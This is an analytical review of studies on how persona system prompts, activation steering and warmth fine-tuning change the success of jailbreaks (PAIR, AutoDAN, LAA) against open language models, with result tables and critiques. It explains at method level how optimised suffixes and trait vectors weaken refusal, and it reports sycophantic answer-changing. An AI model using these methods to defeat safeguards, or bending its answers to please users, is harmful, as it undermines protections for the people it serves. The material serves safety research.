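In the bullying study, the attacker wrote each message after reading the target's last reply, so a persona could affect the attack as well as the target's behavior. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* by generating each attack once, against a model in its default state, then sending the same text to the model under five system prompts. Any change in the ASR must therefore come from the system prompt.

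Each prompt described a person high in one Big Five trait. The researchers tested seven open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using 50 AdvBench requests and three existing attacks, none of them designed to exploit personality. Liu and Lin had also used two of these attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN. The third, LAA, appends a string of text to the request and adjusts that string using the model's probabilities for the next word. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. On 100 answers that three people also labelled, GPT-4 agreed with the majority label 92% of the time.

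Without an attack, harmful requests had an ASR of 0% in every state, so no personality was enough by itself to produce a harmful answer in this test. Personality could still make a model more likely to answer plain harmful requests, but by too little for this test to detect. On Llama-2-7B, the conscientious prompt raised LAA's ASR from 2% to 58%, a shift of about 4.2 in log-odds. If the model answered one plain request in 10,000 by default, the same shift would raise that rate to about 0.7%, and a test of 50 requests would usually have no successes.

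In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the ASR above the default, but chance alone would produce a similar count. If the personalities had no systematic effect and only accidents of wording separated the six results for each combination, the default would have the highest ASR about one time in six, so at least one of the five personalities would beat it in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations. The size of the changes is better evidence that personality affects the ASR.

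### No trait is safe or unsafe everywhere

The changes were largest under LAA. The table shows its ASR for each model and personality.

| Target model | Default | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2% | 14% | 58% | 16% | 10% | 44% |
| Llama-2-13B | 14% | 38% | 14% | 18% | 6% | 22% |
| Llama-3-8B | 88% | 84% | 76% | 80% | 72% | 72% |
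| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 82% | 86% | 38% | 52% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 96% | 90% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 100% | 92% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 98% | 94% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The agreeable prompt raised the ASR from 2% to 10% on Llama-2-7B but lowered it from 14% to 6% on Llama-2-13B and from 90% to 52% on Llama-3.1-8B. The conscientious prompt, which describes a cautious person who thinks about consequences, raised Llama-2-7B's ASR by 56 points, the largest rise for any of the five personalities. The same prompt made no difference on Llama-2-13B and lowered the ASR by 2 to 12 points on the other five models. Even on Llama-2-7B, the prompt had almost no effect under PAIR or AutoDAN.

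The next table counts how often each personality raised or lowered the ASR across all 21 combinations, with the changes in percentage points.

| Personality | Raised | Lowered | No change | Average change | Largest rise | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 13 | 5 | 3 | +3.1 | +24 | −8 |
| Conscientiousness | 8 | 8 | 5 | +1.6 | +56 | −12 |
| Extraversion | 13 | 6 | 2 | −0.5 | +14 | −52 |
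| Agreeableness | 6 | 9 | 6 | −4.9 | +10 | −52 |
| Neuroticism | 12 | 5 | 4 | +2.8 | +42 | −18 |

Agreeableness was the only trait that lowered the ASR more often than it raised it. However, most of its average effect comes from Llama-3.1-8B, where the ASR fell by 38 points under LAA and by 52 under AutoDAN. Without that model, the average change is about half a point.

This conflicts with Liu and Lin's results, in which an agreeable persona raised the ASR of both PAIR and AutoDAN on all three models they tested. Here the agreeable prompt raised the ASR of those two attacks in 4 of 14 combinations and lowered it in 6. Liu and Lin attacked more capable models, which may account for the difference. The wording may also matter, because Park and colleagues' agreeable prompt puts as much weight on morality and compassion as on cooperation. PAIR may also work better when it can revise its prompts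 against an agreeable target, which it could not do here.

Under LAA, the extraverted prompt cut Llama-3.1-8B's ASR from 90% to 38%, and the agreeable prompt cut it to 52%. These results also count against an earlier claim. *The Better Angels of Machine Personality* (2024) used the Myers–Briggs scheme, which sorts people by four either-or preferences, and found that models with more extraversion, intuition or feeling were easier to jailbreak. It explained the effect of feeling by linking it to agreeableness, which makes models more accommodating. Persona rankings may be more consistent when there is no attack, since Li and colleagues found that, for direct requests, system-prompt personas kept the same order of danger across model families.

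### How solid the changes are

Each success in the 50 requests adds 2 percentage points to the success rate, so the agreeable prompt's effect on each of the two Llama-2 models amounts to four requests. Because every state was tested on the same requests, small differences are more trustworthy than they would be between separate samples. Still, if only four outcomes changed, all four would go the same way by chance one time in eight.

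Larger and separate tests support both changes. When Park and colleagues repeated the Llama-2-7B test with all 520 AdvBench requests, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% in the default state to 12.5% with the agreeable prompt and 53.9% with the conscientious one. For Llama-2-13B, the agreeable prompt lowered the ASR from 27% to 7% on the MaliciousInstruct requests and from 6% to 2% on JailbreakBench. The same agreeable prompt therefore seems to have opposite effects on two sizes of the same model.

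But on those two sets, Llama-2-7B had an ASR of 0% in all six states. The scoring method doesn't account for the difference, because those tests searched for refusal phrases, which tends to overcount successful attacks, and the same method gave 56% for the conscientious prompt on AdvBench. The largest personality effect therefore depends on which harmful requests the researchers used, and they don't explain why.

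The effect of personality also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Park and colleagues set it to zero, so the target always wrote the most likely next word. At a temperature of 1, the value used in the original LAA work, LAA's default ASR on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 20% and the gaps between personalities narrowed. With AutoDAN, by contrast, results were similar for every personality at zero, and the gaps widened as the temperature rose.

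Protection also varied by type of request. On Llama-2-7B, the attack failed in all six personality states for only 12% of the 162 AdvBench requests about malicious software. It failed in all six for two-thirds of the requests for terrorist content, but there were only 12 of those. Counting a success in any state gives the attack six chances at each request, so these figures describe the worst case, in which the attacker can choose the system prompt.

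### Rewording the personality

A single prompt might weaken refusal because of a phrase unrelated to the trait. To check, Park and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each prompt, kept ten versions of each that stayed close in meaning, and tested them on Llama-2-13B under LAA. The default ASR was 14%.

| Personality | Original wording | Average of ten rewordings | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 38% | 46.8% | 40–56% |
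| Neuroticism | 22% | 36.8% | 24–46% |
| Extraversion | 18% | 34.8% | 26–48% |
| Conscientiousness | 14% | 20.0% | 12–30% |
| Agreeableness | 6% | 18.4% | 8–32% |

The order of the traits stayed the same. Differences between traits, rather than between rewordings of one trait, accounted for nearly three-quarters of the variation in ASR on this model and attack (eta squared = 0.735).

The agreeableness effect changed direction with rewording. The original wording lowered the ASR to 6%, but the ten rewordings averaged 18.4%, which is above the default, and only one of them was below it. Anyone who had tested only the original would have concluded that agreeableness protects this model, but most of the rewordings suggest it slightly increases risk.

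For four of the five traits, the original wording had a lower ASR than all its rewordings. If rewording made no difference, the original would have the lowest ASR about one time in eleven for each trait, so something about the rewording probably raised the ASR. Substituting synonyms may have made the prompts less like ordinary English, and so less like the text on which the model learned to refuse. That would fit mismatched generalisation, but no one has tested it.

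The rewordings also kept the number of sentences, their order and roughly their length. The agreeable prompt has 105 words and the openness prompt 47, so the prompts for different traits still differed in length after rewording. Length can't fully explain the results, since the neurotic prompt is almost as long as the agreeable one and had twice its average ASR. A stronger test would use descriptions of the same trait written from scratch by different people.

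### Tuning the attack to the personality

Park and colleagues also tested whether preparing an attack against a model that already has the personality makes it more effective. They reran LAA's search with each personality in place and compared the results with those for the original attack text. The new attacks raised the ASR by at most 4 points and lowered it by as much as 12. In about 80% of cases, the search produced the same added text as before.

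This is evidence against one simple form of matching, but it doesn't test Liu and Lin's theory. LAA searches for text that makes a compliant opening more probable. It doesn't choose among kinds of social pressure, so it has no obvious way to exploit a target's agreeableness. On several of the models, the original attack already succeeded more than 90% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

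### A score for sensitivity to personality

A single ASR hides all this variation, so Park and colleagues proposed reporting a second number, the State Sensitivity Indicator (SSI):

$$\text{SSI}=1-2\sigma$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the model's ASRs, written as fractions, across the default state and the five personalities. The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, so the SSI runs from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means the ASR was the same in every state.

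Llama-2-7B's rates under LAA were 2, 14, 58, 16, 10 and 44%, with a mean of 24%. The squared distances from the mean are 484, 100, 1,156, 64, 196 and 400, which add up to 2,400. Dividing by six gives 400, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 20 percentage points or 0.20. The SSI is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.60.

The SSI distinguishes between models that look alike in their default states. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had default ASRs of 88% and 90%, but SSIs of 0.88 and 0.62. But the SSI ignores the direction of change. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-7B got nearly the same low score, although every personality made the first safer and the second less safe. Vicuna-7B scored 0.98 because LAA broke it at least 94% of the time whatever its personality. A company choosing a model would learn more from each model's default ASR and its highest ASR in any state than from the SSI.

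### Everyday roles

Few products give a chatbot a trait such as neuroticism, so Park and colleagues also tested 15 role prompts that ordinary users had shared online, such as an English tutor, a data analyst and a résumé editor. They used LAA again, on the two Llama-2 models. On Llama-2-13B, the philosophy tutor role raised the ASR from 14% to 64%, and the software performance engineer role lowered it by 10 percentage points. Eleven of the roles raised it, three lowered it and one made no difference.

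On Llama-2-7B, every role raised the ASR from its default of 2% to between 10% and 86%. The median was 60%, slightly higher than the 58% for the most effective of the five personalities. Jobs that imply no particular temperament therefore weakened this model as much as personality descriptions did.

These results bear on the question Bose left open of whether having any role lowers refusal, regardless of its traits. That may well be true for Llama-2-7B, since all 20 personalities and roles made it easier to jailbreak. But this study lacks the control needed to settle the question, a system prompt of similar length that assigns no role. On Llama-2-13B, the content of the role clearly mattered, because some roles raised the ASR and others lowered it.

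A role's ASR on one model also did not predict its ASR on the other; the correlation across the 15 roles was about −0.1. The philosophy tutor had the highest ASR on the larger model but ranked twelfth on the smaller one, and a front-end developer role had an ASR of 68% on the smaller model and 6% on the larger. If ASRs differ this much between two sizes of one model, a list of risky personas drawn up for one product is unlikely to be much use for another.

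### Predicting success from the model's activations

Park and colleagues then looked for a sign of the personality effect inside the model, drawing on evidence that refusal depends on a single direction in the activations. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the activations at the prompt's last word whether an attack would succeed. The training data came from Llama-2-13B under LAA, with 50 requests in each of six states.

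The probe's accuracy is given as AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5. The probe's AUROC was about 0.97 on answers held back from training and 0.89 on the 15 everyday roles, which it had not seen. States with higher average probe scores also had higher ASRs, with a correlation of 0.94 for the personalities and 0.61 for the roles.

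The correlation of 0.94 adds little evidence beyond the AUROC, because a probe that scores successes higher than failures will almost automatically give a higher average to a state with more successes. The AUROC may also be somewhat inflated. The same 50 requests appear in every state, so unless the researchers kept all six copies of a request together when they split the data, the probe could have learned which requests are easy to jailbreak. The drop to 0.89 on new roles shows that some of what the probe learned was specific to the personality prompts.

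The probe predicts the outcome from the model's activations before the model writes a word, but this doesn't show that the activations cause the outcome, and Park and colleagues don't claim that they do. There is also little reason to expect the same probe to work on other attacks. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) trained probes on 35 kinds of attack against five open models. Accuracy was at least 70% for every model on kinds of attack included in training, but often fell below chance on kinds left out. Different attacks seem to defeat refusal in different ways, which may be one reason the same personality helps one attack and hinders another.

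### Personality prompts on larger models

Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, tested personality prompts on larger models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. They set each Big Five trait to high, medium or low with a list of adjectives in the system prompt, then gave the models standard multiple-choice tests. They tried no jailbreaks or harmful requests, so they measured which answers a model picks, not whether it refuses.

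Unlike Park and colleagues, they included low agreeableness. The table shows how it affected results on two tests. In one, the model judges whether everyday actions are morally wrong. The other measures how often a model changes its answer to a factual question after the user rejects it.

| Model | Moral questions correct: default | Low agreeableness | Changes its answer: default | Low agreeableness | High agreeableness |
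|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.4% | 41.3% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 38.4% | 79.2% | 6.4% | 92.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.0% | 43.0% | 91.7% | 58.1% | 91.5% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 64.9% | 44.7% | 62.5% | 23.9% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.5% | 39.5% | 40.5% | 13.2% | 40.0% |

Low agreeableness lowered the moral scores of all five models by 20 to 32 points, but it also made all five less likely to back down. This fits the explanation suggested for the bullying results, that a disagreeable character is harder to pressure but cares less about other people. Attacks that rely on pressure might then work less well on such a character, while requests that need only indifference to the victims might work better. High agreeableness had no consistent effect on backing down.

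The adjectives for low agreeableness include "immoral" and "dishonest", so a model that gives immoral answers is following the prompt. Guessing would score about 50% on the moral questions, and the disagreeable models scored below that, which suggests that they often recognised the accepted answer and chose the other one. GPT-4.1's score on a general knowledge test fell by less than a point, so it had not simply become less capable.

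Low conscientiousness affected some models much more than others. GPT-4.1's general knowledge score fell from 84.6% to 67.8%, its moral score fell from 71.4% to 38.7%, and it changed its answer 98.8% of the time. DeepSeek-V3's general knowledge and moral scores fell by 1.1 and 4.5 points. According to the paper's discussion, three models, including Llama-4-Maverick, lost 20 to 40 points on safety tests, but in the full results Llama-4-Maverick lost at most about 12.

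Fitz and colleagues count lower scores on a test of hazardous knowledge among the harms of low conscientiousness. The test asks factual questions about biology, chemistry and computer security whose answers could help someone cause harm, so a model that gets more of them wrong is, if anything, less useful to an attacker. A careless persona that picks wrong answers on every subject will look both less ethical and less dangerous.

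Combining traits also had effects that the single traits don't predict. When the researchers added low agreeableness and high neuroticism to low conscientiousness, GPT-4.1's general knowledge score recovered to 84.1%, but its moral score stayed low at 45.0%. The combined prompt evidently suggested a different character, perhaps one who was malicious rather than incompetent. This casts doubt on predicting the risk of a full personality by adding up the effects of its traits.

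### Old models and few personas

All seven models in the fixed-attack study came out in 2023 or 2024, and much stronger models have replaced them. LAA succeeded against three of the seven more than 90% of the time with no personality prompt. The five personality prompts describe only people high in a trait, so the study can't compare an agreeable model with a disagreeable one. Park and colleagues also point out that real products differ in conversation history, stored facts about the user and access to tools.

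The closest evidence from newer models comes from describing the user rather than the model. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 176 tasks to carry out with tools. Each task came either alone or after a few ordinary sentences about the user's job and hobbies. On the harmful versions of the tasks, the added sentences generally made the models complete less and refuse more. They also lowered scores on the harmless versions, from 62.3% to 55.7% for GPT-5.2 and from 59.5% to 50.7% for Opus 4.5. Context unrelated to safety therefore still affected these newer models, but the changes were much smaller than the largest ones on Llama-2-7B and mostly made the models more cautious.

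## Personality changed inside the model

Because a personality prompt is also an instruction, weaker refusals could come from the trait or from the model's tendency to follow instructions. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by changing the model's internal activations instead. The system prompt and the user's message then stay the same, and neither mentions a personality.

### Activation steering and the refusal direction

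A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Its state at each word, after each layer, is a list of several thousand numbers called a vector. Activation steering adds a second, fixed vector to that state:

$$h' = h + a\,v$$

Here $h$ is the original state, $h'$ is the steered state, $v$ is a direction associated with a trait, and $a$ is the steering strength. A negative $a$ steers towards the opposite trait.

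To find $v$ for agreeableness, researchers run the model on many pairs of sentences, one typical of an agreeable person and one of a disagreeable person, and average the differences in its activations. Anything else that differs consistently between the two sets also ends up in $v$.

Researchers can use the same method to find a refusal direction, $r$, by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal depends on a single direction. Later work found several refusal directions, so using only $r$ is a simplification.

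If $v$ and $r$ both have length 1, the product $v\cdot r$ measures their overlap. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Steering moves the model along the refusal direction by the strength times the overlap:

$$h'\cdot r = h\cdot r + a\,(v\cdot r)$$

If the trait direction has an overlap of −0.2 with the refusal direction, each unit of steering towards the trait also moves the model's activations 0.2 units away from refusal. This could happen with agreeableness if a model's activations on cooperative text resemble its activations when it complies with a request.

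Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested this on six open models with the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. They steered the models towards various traits and opinions, with and without two simple jailbreaks. Depending on the vector, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised it. A vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered it, but also made the models refuse more harmless requests. The trait or opinion a vector represents is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on safety.

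The overlap with refusal predicted a vector's effect on the ASR much better. Under one of the jailbreaks, the correlation between the two was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the models, while the smallest showed no clear relationship. The published p-values imply only about nine vectors per model, but the pattern is still strong.

To test whether the vectors' overlap with $r$ causes the change in ASR or only predicts it, Li, Fastowski and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along $r$ and steered again. The effect on the ASR typically shrank by only 15–25%, so the measured overlap directly accounts for a minority of it. The rest may remain because later layers rebuild the missing part, or because the vectors also overlap with other refusal directions.

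Trait vectors can also overlap. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built vectors for five behavioural traits, and all five mainly made the model act more independently and defer less to the user. The persistence and risk-calibration vectors changed independence more than they changed the traits they were named after. A vector labelled "agreeableness" may likewise change several behaviours at once.

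### Twenty-five personas in the system prompt

*Persona Non Grata*, by a different group, directly compares steering with prompting. Li and colleagues wrote 25 Big Five personas: ten that raise or lower one trait, ten that combine traits, four based on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and a neutral one. They set each persona in three ways: by system prompt alone, by system prompt plus five harmless example exchanges, and by steering. They sent about 380 harmful requests in eight areas, from medical advice to violence, with no added attack. Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers.

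Three people also labelled 100 answers, but the published figure measures their agreement with one another, not with the classifier. On a separate 1,500 answers, Llama Guard 3 matched the majority vote of three automated judges 90.5% of the time, but it was one of those judges.

The table shows the ASR for some of the system-prompt personas. With 380 requests, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points for rates near 40% and 1 percentage point for rates near 3%.

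| Persona | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.3% | 10.7% | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| High agreeableness | 2.7% | 7.0% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| Low agreeableness | 11.3% | 20.8% | 40.5% | 47.8% |
| High conscientiousness | 5.4% | 19.3% | 7.7% | 8.3% |
| Low conscientiousness | 41.4% | 42.0% | 35.2% | 47.0% |
| High neuroticism | 31.3% | 23.0% | 31.8% | 33.8% |
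| High conscientiousness and agreeableness | 3.7% | 12.3% | 7.5% | 6.8% |
| Low agreeableness, high conscientiousness and extraversion | 4.0% | 21.7% | 10.0% | 11.7% |

Low conscientiousness was the most dangerous single trait on Llama and Gemma and the second most dangerous on both Qwen models. On every model, disagreeable personas answered three to five times as many harmful requests as agreeable ones. Liu and Lin found the reverse, but the personas here were not pressured to comply. An agreeable persona may be less willing to help with something harmful when simply asked, but easier to persuade.

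Disagreeable personas also complied with few harmful requests when they were conscientious. On the Qwen models, adding high conscientiousness and extraversion to low agreeableness cut the ASR from 40.5% to 10.0% and from 47.8% to 11.7%. Extraversion could in principle be responsible, but conscientiousness is the more likely cause because the careless personas complied so often.

Comparisons with the neutral persona are less reliable. Its prompt told the model that it was a helpful AI assistant, while the sample prompts for the other personas told it that it was a person with certain traits. All 24 other personas were less safe than the neutral one on both Qwen models, and 23 of the 24 were less safe on Llama and Gemma. Some of that gap may come from giving the model any role other than an assistant, an effect Bose did not control for.

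The ASRs for single traits did not reliably predict those for combinations. Calm personas (low neuroticism) had ASRs of 5–15%, and so did conscientious, agreeable ones, except on Llama (3.7%). A persona with all three qualities reached 47.8% on Gemma and 43.5% on the larger Qwen model. Li and colleagues don't explain this, but something in the wording may be responsible. Their narcissist and Machiavellian personas have identical trait scores and differ only in how the prompt frames them, yet their ASRs differed by 4 to 12 points. The narcissist had the lower ASR on Gemma but the higher one on the other three models.

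Even so, the order of the personas was fairly consistent across models. The rank correlation was 0.96 between the two Qwen models, which are closely related, and 0.71 to 0.76 between models from different families.

### Steering the same personas

The next table gives the average ASR over the 24 personas other than the neutral one.

| Model | System prompt | System prompt and examples | Steering |
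|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

Adding examples made Llama and Gemma much safer, even though the examples showed the persona in action. A few harmless exchanges may bring back a model's usual behaviour. Li and colleagues tested this on Llama with neutral examples and, supposedly, no persona. The ASR was 2.8%, slightly below the 3.3% baseline. But they also report 9.1% for this control in the slot for the careless persona and 0.6% in the slot for the agreeable one. Those figures should be nearly identical if the prompt contained no persona, so some persona text may have been left in.

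Steering had its most striking effect on Llama. When prompted, the persona with high conscientiousness and high agreeableness was close to the neutral baseline, at 3.8% (3.7% in the full results). When steered, it was the most dangerous persona of all, at 81.8%. The rise appeared in all eight areas of harm. The steered answers that the researchers inspected were coherent and on topic, so the classifier mistaking garbled text for harmful answers doesn't explain the rise.

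One objection is that steering may just impose a personality more strongly than a prompt does. In the first of two tests of this, Li and colleagues had a judge model rate how strongly the prompted and the steered Llama expressed their assigned traits in answers to 50 everyday questions. Averaged over three personas, the steering strength they had already used came closest to matching prompting. At that strength, the careless persona was safer when steered than when prompted (29.5% against 41.4%), so steering doesn't make every persona less safe. The match was only approximate, and a weaker setting would have matched the conscientious, agreeable persona slightly better.

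Second, they steered five personas at five strengths. At the weakest strength, the average ASR was 11.3%, below the average for system prompts. Yet the personas' order from most to least dangerous was almost the reverse of their order under prompting, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The reported p-value is 0.037, but 10 of the 120 possible orders of five personas give a correlation at least that strong in either direction, so chance would produce such a correlation about 8% of the time. Across all 24 personas at the main strength, the correlation was −0.37, which is a weak tendency overall, although the reversal is very clear for a few personas.

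The combined persona's lead is also less meaningful than it seems. Steering towards openness alone produced 81.0%, less than a percentage point behind. The researchers added the conscientiousness and agreeableness vectors together at full strength. Given the overlap they report between the two, the sum is about 1.7 times as long as either vector alone, so the combined persona was steered more strongly than any single-trait persona.

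### What the geometry explains

On Llama, the refusal direction accounts for part of this pattern. The table shows the ASR after steering towards each end of each trait. The last column shows the overlap between the trait vector and the refusal direction, averaged over the eight steered layers.

| Trait | Steered high | Steered low | Overlap with refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 81.0% | 40.7% | −0.12 |
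| Conscientiousness | 77.2% | 29.5% | −0.17 |
| Extraversion | 48.0% | 62.5% | −0.06 |
| Agreeableness | 72.3% | 45.3% | −0.16 |
| Neuroticism | 8.7% | 62.5% | +0.07 |

These overlaps are small, but two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would typically overlap by only about 0.02. The signs of the overlaps mostly match the effects of steering. Openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness point away from refusal, and steering towards them was more dangerous than steering in the opposite direction. Neuroticism points towards refusal, and steering towards it was by far the safest. Extraversion, which has the weakest overlap, is the exception.

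Li and colleagues conclude that conscientiousness, rather than agreeableness, is the trait most opposed to refusal. Across the 17 layers they measured, the average alignment with refusal was −0.16 for conscientiousness and −0.11 for agreeableness. But they steered only eight of those layers, and in those eight the two traits were almost level, with agreeableness more opposed to refusal in five. On this evidence, agreeableness is about as opposed to refusal inside Llama as conscientiousness is, even though an agreeable system prompt made the model very slightly safer.

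The results for the low end of each trait are a bigger problem for the geometric explanation. The vector for low agreeableness is the vector for high agreeableness reversed, so it points towards refusal and should lower the ASR below its baseline of 3.3%. Instead, the ASR rose to 45.3%. In log-odds of an unsafe answer, steering towards agreeableness added about 4.3 and steering away from it added about 3.2. Most of the increase therefore occurred in both directions, and only the difference between them depends on the direction of steering. The experiment lacks a control that uses a random vector of the same length. If that also raised the ASR to 40% or 50%, much of what looks like a personality effect on Llama would be the result of disturbing the model's activations in any direction.

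### Models that steering barely changed

Gemma and the larger Qwen model showed no such reversal. The conscientious, agreeable persona went from 12.3% when prompted to 11.5% when steered on Gemma, and from 6.8% to 1.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. Results on the smaller Qwen model were less clear-cut. The same persona rose from 7.5% to 23.5%, and the conscientious, extraverted, disagreeable one rose from 10.0% to 44.5%, the highest of any steered persona on that model. Steering towards conscientiousness alone gave only 3.5%, so that trait by itself can't have caused these increases.

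Li and colleagues suggest that Gemma and the larger Qwen model have safety mechanisms that resist this kind of disturbance. Another possibility is that the steering was too weak to have any effect. They used the same numerical strength on every standard model, but the size of activations varies between models, so a strength that is large for one can be trivial for another. Llama was the only model on which they checked that steering changed the expressed personality. Gemma's ASR averaged 10.8% under steering, compared with 10.7% for the neutral persona, and its steered personas all fell between 9.5% and 11.7%, as one would expect if the vectors had hardly affected the model.

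The paper also misreports the rank correlation between steered personas on Llama and on Gemma. An appendix gives it as 0.70 and describes the rankings as preserved, which contradicts the paper's main argument. The individual rates in the same appendix give a correlation of about 0.2, which fits the argument.

### Models that reason before answering

Li and colleagues also tested ten of the personas on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before answering. Across both kinds of prompting, the ASR was 17.9% for the DeepSeek model and 15.2% for QwQ. Li and colleagues describe reasoning as a partial defence, but the results give little sign that reasoning itself helped. The ten personas include many of the most dangerous, so the fair comparison is with the same ten on the other models, where the averages work out at about 14% for Llama, 15% for Gemma,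 26% for Qwen3.5-9B and 29% for Qwen3.5-27B. The reasoning models did better than the Qwen models but no better than Llama and Gemma. The comparison is rough because the reasoning models were tested on a smaller set of requests, and both are well behind current models.

Steering affected the two models differently. On the DeepSeek model, the conscientious, agreeable persona again came out worst, at 60.0%, compared with 9.4% for the careless one. The researchers used much stronger steering here, and the neutral persona was at 28.8%. They attribute that figure to the steering strength, although a neutral persona should have no trait vectors to add. In a small check at the ordinary strength, the conscientious, agreeable persona was at 51.2% and the careless one at 33.8%, so the order held with a narrower gap. QwQ averaged 9.3% and showed no clear reversal.

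Self-corrections and references to safety rules appeared more often in QwQ's written reasoning than in the DeepSeek model's. Li and colleagues counted these passages by matching phrases and treat the result as a hypothesis.

### Why prompted rankings agree here and not under attack

The stable order of prompted personas seems to conflict with the fixed-attack experiments of Park and colleagues, in which no trait was safe or dangerous everywhere. The biggest difference between the studies is that Li and colleagues sent plain requests, while Park and colleagues sent text that an algorithm had optimised to defeat refusal.

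When a request is plain, the meaning of the persona can affect whether a model refuses. Different models learn what a careless person is like from similar kinds of text, so a careless persona should make most of them less likely to refuse. An optimised attack instead exploits peculiarities of one model, often with text that means nothing to a reader. A system prompt changes the context around that text, and whether this helps or hinders the attack may have little to do with the trait the prompt describes.

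Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, so their rankings can be roughly compared. With plain requests, the order of the five high-trait personas from most to least dangerous was neuroticism, openness, extraversion, conscientiousness, agreeableness. Under the strongest optimised attack, it was conscientiousness, openness, neuroticism, agreeableness, extraversion. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.1. Five personas is a very small sample, and the studies used different prompt wording and judges, but the result is what one would expect if the attack changes the ranking.

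The range of personas doesn't explain the disagreement. Even among Li and colleagues' five high-trait personas alone, neuroticism came first or second on all four models, and agreeableness came last or second to last. Their full set also included villains and careless characters, and such widely separated extremes could by themselves make the rankings agree.

Studies can disagree even when they use plain requests. For Llama, a disagreeable persona had an unsafe rate of about 11% both here and in the bullying experiments of Xu and colleagues when the attacker only repeated the request. For Gemma-3-27B, low agreeableness made the model much safer in the bullying study, but here it roughly doubled the unsafe rate compared with neutral. Repeating a request over five turns may be a different test from asking once.

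### Personality trained into the model

Steering lasts only while someone keeps adding the vector. Further training has a more lasting effect because it changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. Companies use such training to give their products a character.

*The Better Angels of Machine Personality* found that models with more feeling, extraversion or intuition were easier to jailbreak. Zhang and colleagues tested three jailbreaks on 16 models, one for each Myers–Briggs type, that other researchers had trained from Llama-2-7B. For extraversion, the success rate rose by 1.46%, 10.47% and 15.9%, from the weakest attack to the strongest.

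Each of the eight models trained towards feeling has a counterpart trained towards its opposite, thinking, with the same other three preferences. But there is only one model for each of the 16 types, so chance variation in training could account for some of the differences. The training texts may also have differed in ways unrelated to type, such as how often they showed someone declining a request.

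Another of the paper's results is evidence against treating these traits as causes. Zhang and colleagues compared 11 open models before and after the training that makes them safe and helpful, and extraversion rose in eight of them. If extraversion itself made models unsafe, it would be odd for safety training to increase it so often. More likely, training changes many things at once, and a questionnaire measures only some of them.

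The most careful study of training for a friendly manner found no change in refusals. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer while keeping their content, then trained five models on the results, including GPT-4o itself. The warm models' error rates on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 11 points higher when the user stated a wrong belief. When three of the models were instead trained on cold rewrites of the same conversations, they did about as well as the originals or better, so the warmth, rather than the extra training, probably caused the mistakes.

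However, the warm models refused harmful requests on AdvBench about as often as the originals did. This is good evidence that a model can become warmer and more sycophantic without losing its ordinary refusals. It also fits earlier signs that sycophancy is a poor proxy for jailbreak risk.

Ibrahim and colleagues drew equally on six kinds of conversation, including refusals, to avoid accidentally training refusals away. About a sixth of the conversations therefore showed the model how to refuse warmly, which explains the result. A company that trained only on friendly, helpful replies might get a different result.

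The test could also have missed a small effect. Warmth raised the log-odds of a wrong answer by about 0.43. The same shift would raise an unsafe response rate of 1% to about 1.5%, or two or three more unsafe responses to AdvBench's 520 requests. The researchers also did not apply any jailbreak or social pressure, under which a warm model would be most likely to comply. Running persuasion attacks on the warm, cold and original versions of each model would be one of the best available tests of whether agreeableness makes a model easier to jailbreak.

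### Side effects of suppressing a trait

Developers may also want to keep a trait out of a model. In preventative steering, they add the trait's vector during training, so that the weights shift less towards the trait, and remove the vector afterwards. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They trained the models on data that encourages either sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts), and measured refusals with and without the vector.

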